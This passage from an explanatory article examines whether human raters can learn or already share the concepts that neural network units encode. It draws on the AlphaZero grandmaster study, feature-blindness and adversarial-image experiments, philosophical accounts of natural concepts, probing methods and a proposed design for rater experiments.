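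Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each got puzzles on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. They solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to that set, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Before | After, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
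| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The second set of puzzles was new, so participants can't have improved by remembering answers. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. This suggests that teaching helped, but a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time even if teaching had no effect. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The article gives a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small because the published counts imply at least 0.3. At 0.3, the gain would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

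The controls are a bigger problem. Comparing against random positions is a good way to separate learning a concept from learning in general, but the article describes this comparison only for the student network. No grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, so the grandmasters could have learned something more general, such as that the solutions to these puzzles tend to be strange, slow moves, and then looked for such moves in the second round. This would be a general strategy in the sense used earlier for raters.

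Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and argue that top players should be harder to influence in this way because they already look for unusual ideas. That's reasonable, but a player who starts at 0 of 12 may well have begun by looking for normal moves. Training the student network on a concept's positions also improved its play on random positions, so some of what it learned was general, and the same may be true of the players.

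The grandmasters therefore probably learned something from AlphaZero, but it is unclear how much of it was the particular concepts. They are also far stronger than most players. A concept that a world champion picks up from four examples might take an average club player years to learn, or be too hard for them to learn at all.

### Predictive features that people fail to learn

In other cases, people don't learn a feature that a network learns easily. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (*Feature blindness*, 2022) invented objects made of coloured patches that formed five straight segments. Participants sorted the objects into five categories, so guessing would give 20% accuracy.

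At first, both the overall shape and a second feature predicted the category. The second feature varied between experiments. For example, every object in a category might contain one segment of a colour that never appeared in the other categories. After 300 training trials with feedback, people had learned only the shape. They were at chance when they had to rely on the segment's colour alone, and they did no better with the average size of the patches or with one patch of a given colour in a given place.

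This didn't change when shape was less reliable, appearing in only 80% of the training trials while the other feature was always present. A convolutional network instead relied almost entirely on the more reliable feature. Even a network first trained to favour shape switched to the other feature.

Perhaps people simply had no reason to look for a second feature once shape worked. Malhotra and colleagues therefore removed the shapes and trained new groups for 500 trials:

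| Only feature that predicted the category | People's accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole object | 99% |
| Average size of the patches | 52% |
| Colour of one segment | 21% |
| Colour and place of one patch | 17% |

People were already above 94% after 100 trials when the feature was the colour of the whole object. They learned nothing with the last two features, while the network did well on all four.

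In a final experiment, people were told which kind of feature to look for, saw two examples, had three seconds per object instead of one, and could earn a larger bonus. They still failed to learn the segment's colour and the single patch after at least 300 trials. People could see the patches clearly. In a separate check, those who saw a highlighted patch could point to the same place in a second image with an error of only about a quarter of a patch.

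The difficulty probably lies in memory. Each object has five segment colours, and only one of them matters. To find out which, you have to remember all five and compare them with the colours of earlier objects in the same category, and there are five categories to keep track of. The rule "red segment means category 1" is easy to state once you know it, but hard to discover in this way. (The final experiment told people that segment colour mattered. They still had to learn which colour went with which category.)

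People needed about 12 trials to learn a one-feature rule in the six-type experiment, but such a rule can be practically unlearnable when there are more features and categories.

However, these results may understate how well raters can learn concepts during interpretability tests. Malhotra and colleagues showed the images only briefly because they were studying recognition rather than problem-solving. Raters in interpretability tests usually see nine strong reference images side by side, so they can compare them and might notice that all nine contain a red segment. The groups without shapes also had only ten people each, and the network had the advantage of going over 2,000 images repeatedly until it stopped improving.

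The first experiments may be more worrying for these tests. People settled on one feature that worked, and none later switched to another. A rater who finds that "dogs" works well enough may never notice that the unit responds to a certain kind of fur, and feedback won't correct her as long as dogs and that fur appear together.

### Can people read images made to fool a network?

Researchers can make pictures that look meaningless to people but that a network assigns to a category with high confidence. If people could learn the network's concepts, or already shared them, they should be able to tell which category the network chooses for such pictures.

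Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, argued that people can learn the concepts that neural networks use. They took 48 pictures that had fooled AlexNet, an influential early image classifier, and asked 200 people to "think like a machine". For each picture, people chose between the network's label and a random label from another picture. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants chose it more often than chance. When all 48 labels were available, 88% of participants still beat chance.

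*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed these data and came to the opposite conclusion. The experiment had 48 pictures and 48 labels, and a participant who agreed with the network on two pictures counted as above chance, as did half of those who agreed on exactly one. Under this rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. The average agreement was about 10%, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants in two versions of the experiment agreed with the network on as many as half the pictures.

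Both descriptions are accurate, since most people did slightly better than chance. But the two-option score of 74% makes people seem to agree with the network much more than they do. Suppose people either know the network's label or guess. Then a score of 74% with two options would mean they know 48% of the labels, while 10% with 48 options would mean they know about 8%. In reality, people can often rule out a random alternative without knowing what the picture is supposed to be.

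Dujmović and colleagues varied the wrong answers offered alongside a network's label for each picture. In one condition, the alternatives for a bright orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano" were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also involve a glowing orange curve. Across ten pictures in this condition, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With random alternatives for the same pictures, the figure was 49.8%. The network was more than 99% confident in its labels with all 1,000 available.

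Zhou and Firestone anticipated the problem. In one experiment, the alternative label was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for a picture it called "bagel", and people still agreed with its first choice 62% of the time on average, well above chance. But the network's second choice isn't necessarily the label that people find most tempting, so the experiment doesn't rule out that people guessed from colours and outlines.

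People did agree with the network on some pictures, such as one labelled "chainlink fence" that looked like a chainlink fence. But when Dujmović and colleagues picked the most and least recognisable pictures for ten of the network's labels, people scored well above chance on the most recognisable and below chance on the least recognisable. They chose the latter to be difficult, so the result doesn't show how common such pictures are. It does show that a network can put a picture people recognise in the same category as one they would call something else.

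This evidence suggests that people do not already share most of the concepts behind such pictures. It does not show whether people could learn them, because both teams measured agreement rather than learning. The volcano example is still relevant to ordinary interpretability tests. Laina and colleagues also found that scores fall when the wrong answer resembles the right one, so people may have barely grasped a concept that looks easy when the alternatives are random.

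### Which concepts could people learn?

The clearest difference is whether people can judge a feature from the object as a whole. People found it easy to judge overall colour and whether something is metal, food or an animal. They failed when the feature was in one of several parts and the other parts were distractions. This probably matters more than whether the rule is simple to state, since "contains a red segment" is simpler to state than anything the grandmasters learned.

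Prior knowledge seems to matter as much. The grandmasters could learn something from a few examples because they already understood the parts of each plan. People who sorted gifts for dinosaurs already knew the whole concept. Prior knowledge can also mislead people, as when they ignored a perfect cue because a familiar kind of cue worked fairly well, or when they expected categories not to be columns.

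Good examples help people learn a little. The moth and skin lesion experiments are the best evidence for this because they had proper control groups. The gains were around 10 percentage points, and the people with the best training still got 40% of the moths wrong.

None of these experiments estimates what share of a network's concepts people could learn. The chess study comes closest. People improved on eight of 13 concepts, but those 13 came from the fewer than 2% of candidates that passed both filters. The teachability filter also used another network as the student, and a network may easily learn a concept that people can't. An interpretability study that picks units at random doesn't filter them this way, so it could include many units that respond to the kind of feature people never learned in 500 trials.

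## What separates a natural concept from one that people can merely learn?

No single property separates natural concepts from merely learnable ones. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several criteria, such as how few examples people need to learn the concept, whether they would form the category unprompted, and whether they see its members as alike. Each criterion works for clear cases and fails for others, so it makes more sense to treat naturalness as a matter of degree that depends on who the raters are. Researchers also disagree about whether an interpretability score should reward natural concepts, teachable concepts or only practical results, and a unit that does well by one standard can do badly by another.

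### How many examples do people need?

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) developed an influential theory of how people learn a word from a few examples. If someone points to a curlew and calls it a "blick", the word could mean curlews, wading birds, all birds or all animals. According to the theory, people weigh each possible meaning *h* by

*p*(*h* | *X*) ∝ *p*(*h*) · (1/|*h*|)ⁿ

where *X* is a set of *n* examples that all fit *h*, |*h*| is the number of things *h* covers, and *p*(*h*) is how plausible *h* seemed beforehand. The last factor favours narrow meanings. If "blick" meant any bird, three examples in a row would probably not all be waders.

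Suppose there are 500 birds, 50 of them waders, and you initially think "bird" is 20 times as likely a meaning as "wader". Seeing one wader multiplies the odds in favour of "wader" by 10, so "bird" is still twice as likely. Seeing three multiplies the odds by 1,000, which makes "wader" 50 times as likely. People do shift in this direction, and apply a new word broadly after one example but narrowly after three similar ones. Psychologists disagree about why. Spencer, Perone and colleagues, who ran three experiments on the effect, contrast the view that learners make structured inferences with the view that attention and memory produce the pattern.

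In this theory, a natural concept has a high *p*(*h*). A merely learnable concept has a low one, so people need more examples to learn it. The number of examples also depends on the alternatives. If the odds against a concept are a million to one and the only alternative covers ten times as many things, the two become equally probable after six examples. If the alternative covers only 20% more, that takes 76. A rater may therefore learn a strange concept quickly because it has no similar alternatives, so quick learning is a good sign of naturalness but not proof.

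The formula also assumes that the examples are random draws from the concept. Laina and colleagues drew their reference images that way, but most tests of single units show raters the examples that activate the unit most strongly. A rater who treats those examples as typical will infer too narrow a concept.

Because raters see weak reference images as well as strong ones, it isn't obvious whether more reference images would make them apply a concept more narrowly or more broadly. *Is Generalization General?* (Lee, Wills and Schlegelmilch, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Hendrickson and colleagues in which people saw either 4 or 12 examples of a category. The extra examples made people apply the category more narrowly when it was the only one they were learning, but more broadly when they were also learning a second one. A rater who sees strong and weak images side by side may be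 closer to the second situation.

People may get *p*(*h*) partly from the categories they meet in everyday life. In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) had a language model write thousands of realistic sorting tasks, such as telling healthy from unhealthy food by its sodium, fat and protein. They trained a small network on these tasks and then gave it the six types of category from the 1961 experiment. Like people, it learned Type I most easily and Type VI least easily, with the others in between, although it learned much faster than people do. A network trained on artificial tasks with straight-line boundaries had as much difficulty with Type II as with Type VI, whereas people find Type II easier.

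### Would people sort or name things this way?

Another idea is that people form natural categories without being asked to. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues showed that members of everyday categories tend to share many features, though there may be no feature they all share. Most birds fly, sing and build nests, for example, but penguins are birds and can't fly. We might expect people who are given unfamiliar things to look for groups of this kind.

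In 1987, Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson invented items that fell into two groups by overall resemblance. When they asked people to divide the items into two groups of equal size, people nearly always sorted by one feature and ignored the rest. People were more likely to use overall resemblance if they knew a reason the features belonged together. If we judged concepts by whether people form them spontaneously, "things with long tails" would be more natural than "bird", so a category that people fail to form spontaneously may still be natural.

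Agreement on a name is easier to measure. People usually call a terrier a "dog" rather than a "terrier" or an "animal". Rosch found that members of categories at this middle level share many features and differ clearly from members of neighbouring categories. Children also tend to learn the names of these categories first.

People can share a category without having a word for it. In 1973 Rosch reported that the Dani of New Guinea, whose language has only two basic colour terms, learned new colour names faster when each name stood for shades around a particularly good example of a colour such as red or blue. A 2000 study of the Berinmo, another New Guinea people, did not find this advantage, so the colour result is contested. Experts may also lack words for what they do. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) notes that people who quickly and reliably sort day-old chicks by sex often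 claim to have no idea how they decide.

Raters who use the same word may not have the same category in mind. Two raters may both call a unit "dog" but disagree about whether wolves count, and you can't tell from the label whether the unit responds to wolves.

### Why fitting the examples is not enough

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how little a perfect record can prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives the definition, in which *t* is some future time:

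*x* is grue if *x* is examined before *t* and green, or is not examined before *t* and blue.

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first emerald examined after *t* will be green if the first hypothesis is true and blue if the second is.

A language with "grue" and "bleen" is logically no more complex than one with "green" and "blue", even though we have to mention a time to define "grue". To argue this, Goodman defined "bleen" as the word for things that are examined before *t* and blue, or not examined before *t* and green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could then define green things as those that are examined before *t* and grue, or not examined before *t* and bleen, so that person would have to mention a time to define "green".

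Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" because they have used it, or words for the same things, in many more predictions. He called such words better *entrenched*. On his account, naturalness depends on a community's history. A neural network has a different history, so it may not extend its categories to new cases as we would.

Xu and Tenenbaum's formula leads to the same conclusion. "Green" and "grue" both fit all the past examples, so if they cover about the same number of things, only the prior, *p*(*h*), can favor one over the other.

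The label a real unit gets can also depend on the pictures used to choose it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used the same automatic method to label 123 units from a scene-recognition network twice, with a different collection of pictures each time. Sixty of the units got very different labels, including one that was labelled "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second.

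The same network was shown two different collections of pictures. Dogs, for instance, appeared in 12% of the pictures in one and 0.5% in the other. Some of these units may respond to several unrelated things, or the labels may have been poor from the start. In either case, a rater who saw only the first collection could do well with the label "pool table" and then fail on the second. This problem is easier to fix than Goodman's, because a researcher can test the unit on more kinds of pictures, whereas no one can distinguish green from grue by examining emeralds before *t*.

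### Do natural concepts have a shape?

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors has a geometric answer to "grue". He represents things as points in a space where similar things lie close together. Colours, for example, vary in hue, intensity and brightness, so each shade is a point in three dimensions. He proposes that a natural property fills a *convex* region *R*, which means that if *x* and *y* are in *R*, everything between them is too:

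λ*x* + (1 − λ)*y* is in *R* for every λ from 0 to 1

If we add time as a dimension, "green" fills one unbroken region, but the region for "grue" isn't convex because it jumps from green to blue at *t*.

Convex regions would also explain how people learn so much from a few examples. A learner can average the examples of each category to get a typical member, or *prototype*, and assign every new thing to the nearest prototype. With ordinary straight-line distance, this always divides the space into convex regions, and the learner only has to remember the prototypes.

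The idea fits some of the laboratory categories well. The Type II category "black squares and white triangles" and its counterpart, "black triangles and white squares", can't both be convex, because the point halfway between a black square and a white triangle is also halfway between a black triangle and a white square, and so would have to belong to both categories. People took about four times as long to learn Type II as to learn a one-feature rule.

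Other categories are harder to explain. An information-integration category with the boundary *x* + *y* = 100 is convex, but people learn it slowly. Gärdenfors can reply that stripe width and angle are separate domains, and that a natural concept should consist of a region in each domain, which a diagonal boundary doesn't allow. But that doesn't explain why people in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments couldn't learn which colour of segment marked each category, since "red" is a convex region of colour space.

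Convexity also depends on whose space you use. Suppose a unit is a direction *v* in a network's internal activity *z*, and we count it as active when *v* · *z* is greater than some threshold. The active region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and such a region is always convex. Every unit of this kind would therefore count as natural in the network's own space, including those no person can make sense of. For an interpretability test, the region would have to be convex in a space built from the raters' judgements of similarity. (The same dependence weakens the answer to Goodman, since a creature that saw grue things as alike would have a space in which "grue" was convex.)

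Hernández Conde argues against the convexity requirement in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, and Gärdenfors himself no longer relies on it alone. In *What Are Natural Concepts?*, Douven and Gärdenfors ask which concepts a good designer would choose for a creature with limited memory. These should be easy to remember, informative, easy to tell apart and learnable from a few examples. Their definition of a natural concept includes any that "could plausibly figure in human thinking", even if nobody has it yet. The earlier definition is narrower because it requires that people can apply the concept with little or no training.

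### Weren't all concepts learned once?

One could object that a natural concept is just a concept that people learned before the experiment. Children have to learn "dog", and the birdwatcher in the earlier example once had to learn "wader".

If people had the concept before they saw the unit, their score is evidence that the network sorts things as they do, but if they learned it from the unit's examples, the score mainly shows that they are good learners. Whether a concept is natural or merely learnable therefore depends on which people are tested and when. Let *A*(*n*) be the accuracy of people from some population on new cases after *n* training trials. For a natural concept, *A*(0) is already close to the highest accuracy they will reach, while for a merely learnable one, *A*(0) is near chance and *A*(*n*) rises with training. Many concepts will fall between the two.

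Chick sexing shows how much the population matters. Hatcheries want chicks sorted by sex within hours of hatching, and professionals sort about 1,000 an hour with over 98% accuracy. Five professionals interviewed for *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) said they needed about 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy, and years to learn all the rare types. They had learned by sexing live birds that experts then checked, and none remembered seeing a simple diagram of what to look for.

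Biederman and Shiffrar asked people with no experience of chick sexing to judge from 18 pictures of genitals whether each chick was male or female. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a page of instructions, which told them where to look and explained that the critical spot bulges in males and is flat or pointed in females. Everyone then judged the same pictures again in a new order. Nobody received feedback at any point.

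| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | about 60% | 84% |
| Novices without instructions | 59% | 54% |
| Professionals | 72% | |

(The article gives 60.5% for the first attempt of "the naive subjects", which may include both groups.)

Repetition can't explain the improvement, because the people without instructions got slightly worse. The groups came from different universities, so assignment wasn't random, but they started at about the same level. The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the novices' and professionals' accuracy on individual pictures rose from 0.21 before the instructions to 0.82 after.

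The novices hadn't become better than the professionals at the real job. T. H. Canfield had made the pictures for a poultry-science journal to show rare and difficult types, and a professional can squeeze a live chick to see the shape more clearly. Still, the experiment makes "little or no training" harder to define. The novices already had the concept of a bulge and only needed to learn where to look for it. Professionals took months of practice to master the same category, while novices became fairly good at it after a minute's reading. How easily people learn a concept therefore depends on the teaching as well as on the concept and the learner.

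People may use a newly learned category much as they use older ones. Lee and colleagues used 24 trials to teach people to sort shades of grey into invented kinds of mineral. People then extended the labels to new shades in an orderly way, so orderly generalisation isn't a reliable sign that someone had the concept before training.

### Should a score reward familiar concepts?

Even if we could tell natural concepts from merely learnable ones, we would still have to decide which of them should give a unit a high score. One standard is how closely the unit matches concepts people already have. The best-known example is *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which defines interpretability as alignment with a set of human concepts and measures it without asking raters to predict anything.

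They assembled a collection of pictures in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the activity level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and marked the area *M* of each picture where it is above that level. They compared this with the area *L* that people had marked for a concept:

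IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|

IoU, or "intersection over union", is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the area that either one covers, with both areas summed over the pictures. A perfect match scores 1. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04, and label the unit with the concept that scores highest.

That threshold is low. If the unit and the concept cover areas of the same size, an IoU of 0.04 means that only about 8% of the unit's active area lies on the concept. This is far more than chance would give for a rare concept, but it's hardly a match. To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked people whether a label described most of a unit's strongest image patches. In the last of a network's five layers of this kind, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, and in the first layer 37%. They accepted 91% and 82% of labels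 that other people had written. (These figures cover only units for which a first group of raters had already accepted the human label.)

A good reason to insist on familiar concepts is that people already have background knowledge about them. If a unit responds to dogs, you can guess what it will do with a dog in a raincoat, and you can see why it would be odd for a loan decision to depend on it. Someone who learned a new category from 20 pictures knows much less about what to expect outside those pictures. Practice by raters also can't raise the score, since the human labels exist before anyone looks at the unit.

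Bau and colleagues also showed that such matches aren't automatic. They randomly mixed the outputs of 256 units without losing any information, so the network could still make exactly the same decisions, but the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Familiar concepts therefore seem to depend on the particular way the network arranges its information, and we can't tell whether they are there from how well the network performs.

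The method's weakness is its list of concepts. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores badly if it matches a human concept missing from the list, and the "baby" cluster from Laina and colleagues' study shows that large sets of labels have such gaps. Worse, a unit may get a label that is only nearly right. Suppose the list has "bird" but not "wader", and birds cover ten times as much area as waders. A unit that responds only to waders would have an IoU of 0.1 with "bird", well above the threshold. Someone who trusted that label could only guess whether the unit responds to a godwit, which is a wader, or a gull, which is not.

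Familiar labels don't always help people predict a model, either. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, people given explanations that used eight human concepts predicted a model's output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people who saw examples instead. Individual scores varied so much that the study doesn't show a clear advantage for the explanations.

### Should it reward whatever people can learn?

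Another standard accepts any concept that people can learn. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that some of what models know lies outside our present concepts, and that this gap will widen as models surpass people. A score that rewards only familiar concepts will miss the things most worth learning. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim describe the chess concepts that grandmasters studied as "alien, but learnable", although that experiment had no comparison group.

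Their proposal is to invent new words for such concepts. A new word is shorter than a paragraph of description, and people can combine it with other words, as they combine "house" with "boat". It also guards against wishful thinking. Researchers once found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the model's version its own name, sentiment*ₘ*, to remind everyone that it probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out. (They don't expect people to learn everything. A new concept should be just beyond what the learner can already manage alone.)

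Hewitt and colleagues agree that ordinary language may be enough to describe a new concept, but they think long descriptions make communication clumsy. For an interpretability score it makes little difference, because a person who needs a paragraph to grasp a concept has still had to learn it.

The researchers also tried the idea by adding a word to a language model called Gemma. They trained only that word's internal representation, so that asking for a "good" answer in the new sense would produce answers the model itself would rate highly. Requests for extremely good answers got an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, and requests for extremely *not* good answers got 3.2. The researchers noticed that the model tended to give refusals low ratings. They did not test whether people who studied these answers could predict the model's ratings, so the experiment shows that a new word can steer a model,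 but not that people can learn the model's concept from it.

A later experiment shows that a concept can be easy to learn without being natural. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained a new word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked the model for synonyms. One of them was "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the word also shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini. No English speaker would guess that "lack" means "brief", but anyone who has read this paragraph can now predict roughly what the word does.

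Accepting every teachable concept would mean accepting "grue", which is also easy to learn, at least from a definition. This would help if a unit really did respond to grue things, because a person who had learned "grue" would predict its responses correctly after *t*, unlike a person who insisted on "green". The more serious difficulty is that a teachable concept has no fixed score. With enough time and a good enough teacher, people might learn almost any category, so a result means little unless the amount and kind of training are reported. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) want models to teach people in conversation and then test whether people can predict the concept on new cases. They point out that the learner's replies shape the teaching, which makes such a test hard to repeat or control.

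### Should it reward only practical success?

Someone who needs to fix a model may not care whether its concepts are familiar or new, only whether an explanation helps people find a fault, correct an error or make a better decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim included tests on real tasks in their 2017 proposal, and Kim and colleagues fall back on such tests when nobody can look up the right answer for a concept. For example, to test whether a chess program has taught a player something, one can check whether the player's rating goes up.

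This standard avoids the argument about naturalness. It also detects units that people can predict perfectly but that have little influence on the network's decisions, a failure that prediction tests can miss.

However, people can succeed without understanding. Some participants in Ross and colleagues' study matched pictures by moving sliders until a percentage stopped rising, and "lack" would help someone get short answers without knowing why it worked. Kim and colleagues similarly warn that their own proposed test, whether people can improve a model, may measure only the improvement. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), language models take the interpretability tests instead of people. Their scores correlate strongly with performance on later tasks, but it is unclear how well the scores reflect what humans would understand.

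### When do the three standards disagree?

The three standards would give these invented units quite different scores:

| Unit | Match with familiar concepts | Learnable by people | Useful for a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to dogs, but hardly affects the network's decisions | High | High | Low |
| Responds to waders, with raters who don't know birds | Low | High | High, if the task is to find why the network confuses godwits with gulls |
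| Responds to a blend of texture and curvature that nobody learns, but switching it off removes a common error | Low | Low | High |

The dog unit would rank first in a study that scores units on how familiar their concepts are and last in one that scores them on practical success, and the blend unit would rank the opposite way. An engineer could reasonably switch off the blend unit and be happy with the result, but someone who has to judge whether the network is safe in a new setting would still not know what the unit had been doing.

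For the wader unit, the answer depends on the raters as well as the standard. With birdwatchers, it would score highly on all three.

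## How can a study separate natural concepts from learned ones?

A study can record how well raters do when they first see a unit, train some of them on it, and compare their improvement with that of raters trained on an artificial category. If both groups improve about equally, the unit's concept was no easier to learn than an arbitrary one. If raters already had the concept, their answers before training should show it. Most of this logic comes from research on probes, which are small classifiers. No interpretability study seems to have applied all of it to human raters, so the design below is a proposal, illustrated with invented results.

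### How do researchers check what a probe has learned?

Researchers train a probe to read some property from a network's internal activity. For example, ELMo, a language model from 2018, turns each word of a sentence into a long list of numbers. A probe could take the list for one word and predict the word's part of speech from 45 tags, such as "singular noun". If it gets 97% right on new sentences, ELMo may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned them from the many labelled words in its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task, as long as the numbers preserve everything about the sentence.

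To find out how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang gave it a *control task*. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 tags at random, favouring common tags to keep the mix realistic, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. Every "dog" might count as a preposition, for example. ELMo can't represent these pairings of words and tags, because Hewitt and Liang made them up after its training. A probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

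They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do about equally well on parts of speech. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on meaningless tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%.

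Selectivity can also complicate a comparison between two layers of a network. Linear probes for parts of speech scored higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can recognise individual words more easily from the first layer, and that this helps it guess their parts of speech.

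### What did the accuracy cost?

Two probes can both finish training at 97% accuracy, even if one needed a hundred examples and the other a million. The first has found information that is easy to extract, while the second may have reached that accuracy by memorising. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that also accounts for the effort needed to reach a given accuracy.

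They imagine that Alice has a list of words with their tags, and Bob has only the words. Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If Alice and Bob share a probe that assigns probability *p* to the correct tag, sending that tag takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1. Without a probe, each of *K* equally likely tags takes log₂ *K* bits.

At first they have no trained probe, so Alice sends a small block of tags at the full price. Both of them then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far, and carry on until Bob has all the tags. The total is the *code length*:

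*L* = *t*₁ · log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *t*₁ is the number of tags in the first block, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the probe assigned to each later tag before training on it. A probe that learns from few examples starts saving bits early, so its code is short.

Voita and Titov used this measure on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, with a probe that had two hidden layers. At ELMo's bottom layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe scored 93.7% on parts of speech and 96.3% on the random tags. By accuracy, then, the layer seems to represent nonsense better than grammar. The code lengths were 173,000 bits for parts of speech and 302,000 for the random tags, which puts the two in the right order. At the next layer the gap was far larger, at 96,000 against 515,000 bits. (The article describes the control codes as at least twice as long, which is slightly generous for the bottom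 layer.)

Code length also depended less on how the researchers set up the probe. They tried ten probes of different sizes and shapes on the bottom layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags with eight of the ten, but code length was shorter for the real tags with all ten.

### From probes to people

A rater's 90% score after training may reflect what she already knew or what she learned in the session, just as a probe's 97% score may reflect the network's representation or the probe's own training. A human version of selectivity would be her accuracy on the model's concept minus the accuracy of similar raters, given equal training, on a control category.

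Zhu, Rogers and Gibson, in *Human Rademacher Complexity*, gave people items with random labels to test how well they could "learn the noise". In learning theory, the better a learner fits random labels, the less its success on real training items guarantees about new ones. *Human Rademacher Complexity* reports that people's ability to fit random labels can be measured, that it varies with the kind of item and the number of training items, and that people's errors on real tasks stayed within the limits the theory sets.

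Researchers can retrain a probe from the same starting point, but a rater who has learned one category brings that experience to the next, as the students in the six-type experiment did. So each rater should train on only one category, either a model's concept or a control, assigned at random.

### A design in four stages

| Stage | Trials | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First encounters | 20, each on a different category | None |
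| Training | 40, all on one further category | For half the raters, chosen at random |
| Transfer test | 20 on the same category, with new images | None |
| Retest a week later | 20 on the same category, with new images | None |

Every trial is a two-alternative forced choice, and before the retest the screen shows the usual reference images.

*First encounters* come as close as possible to measuring what raters can do without training. Each rater judges 20 categories once, a mix of units and controls, and never learns whether she was right. This design needs few raters, because each one provides 20 first answers. Raters can still learn during a trial, since nine strong references can be enough to teach a simple concept. Some raters could therefore see only one or three strong references. A birdwatcher may need just one curlew and one avocet to think of waders, while a newcomer would probably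 do much worse with two pictures than with nine.

*Training* uses a category that the rater has not yet seen. Raters with and without feedback see the same images in the same order, so any difference between the two groups at the end comes from the feedback. The group without feedback shows how much people learn just from seeing more examples, as in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment.

The study should report the whole learning curve, preferably for each rater as well as on average. Suppose every rater suddenly grasps the concept and jumps from 50% to 90% accuracy, but at different times. The average will rise smoothly, even though no rater improved gradually.

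*The transfer test* has to use new images, because raters may remember old ones. It helps if some come from a different collection. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neurons in a language model that seem to encode one simple concept but in fact encode something far more complex. It also distinguishes directions that are meaningful only within one dataset from those that keep their meaning across datasets. A rater can learn the simple concept perfectly and still fail on text or pictures from another source. Some test images should also activate the unit less extremely than the references do, because scores fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues tried this.

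*The retest* shows whether raters have kept the concept. They should see only the name the unit had during training, such as "unit B", because with nine references on the screen they could work out the concept again. A rater who still knows what a wader is might fail because she has forgotten which unit was B, so half the raters could get a single strong reference as a reminder. If one picture of a curlew restores a newcomer's old score, and untrained people with one picture do much worse, the newcomer has probably acquired the concept. Some raters won't come back, so the study should compare the returning raters' scores with their own earlier scores.

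### Two controls

A study can measure memorising by including a *random category*, like the unstructured categories in the psychology experiments. If training images recur, raters' accuracy on this category will rise as they remember the images, and the rise shows how much memory alone could add to a real unit's score.

Memorising doesn't help raters with new images, so this control can't show what they have learned about a unit in general, but it can catch mistakes. If raters score 58% on the transfer test instead of about 50%, something is giving away the answers, such as near-duplicate photographs in the training and test sets.

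The other control needs a rule that carries over to new images but that people are unlikely to know. One candidate is a *random direction* in the network's activity. If *z* is the list of numbers that describes the network's activity for an image, the researcher draws a list *r* of random numbers of the same length and calculates

*r* · *z*

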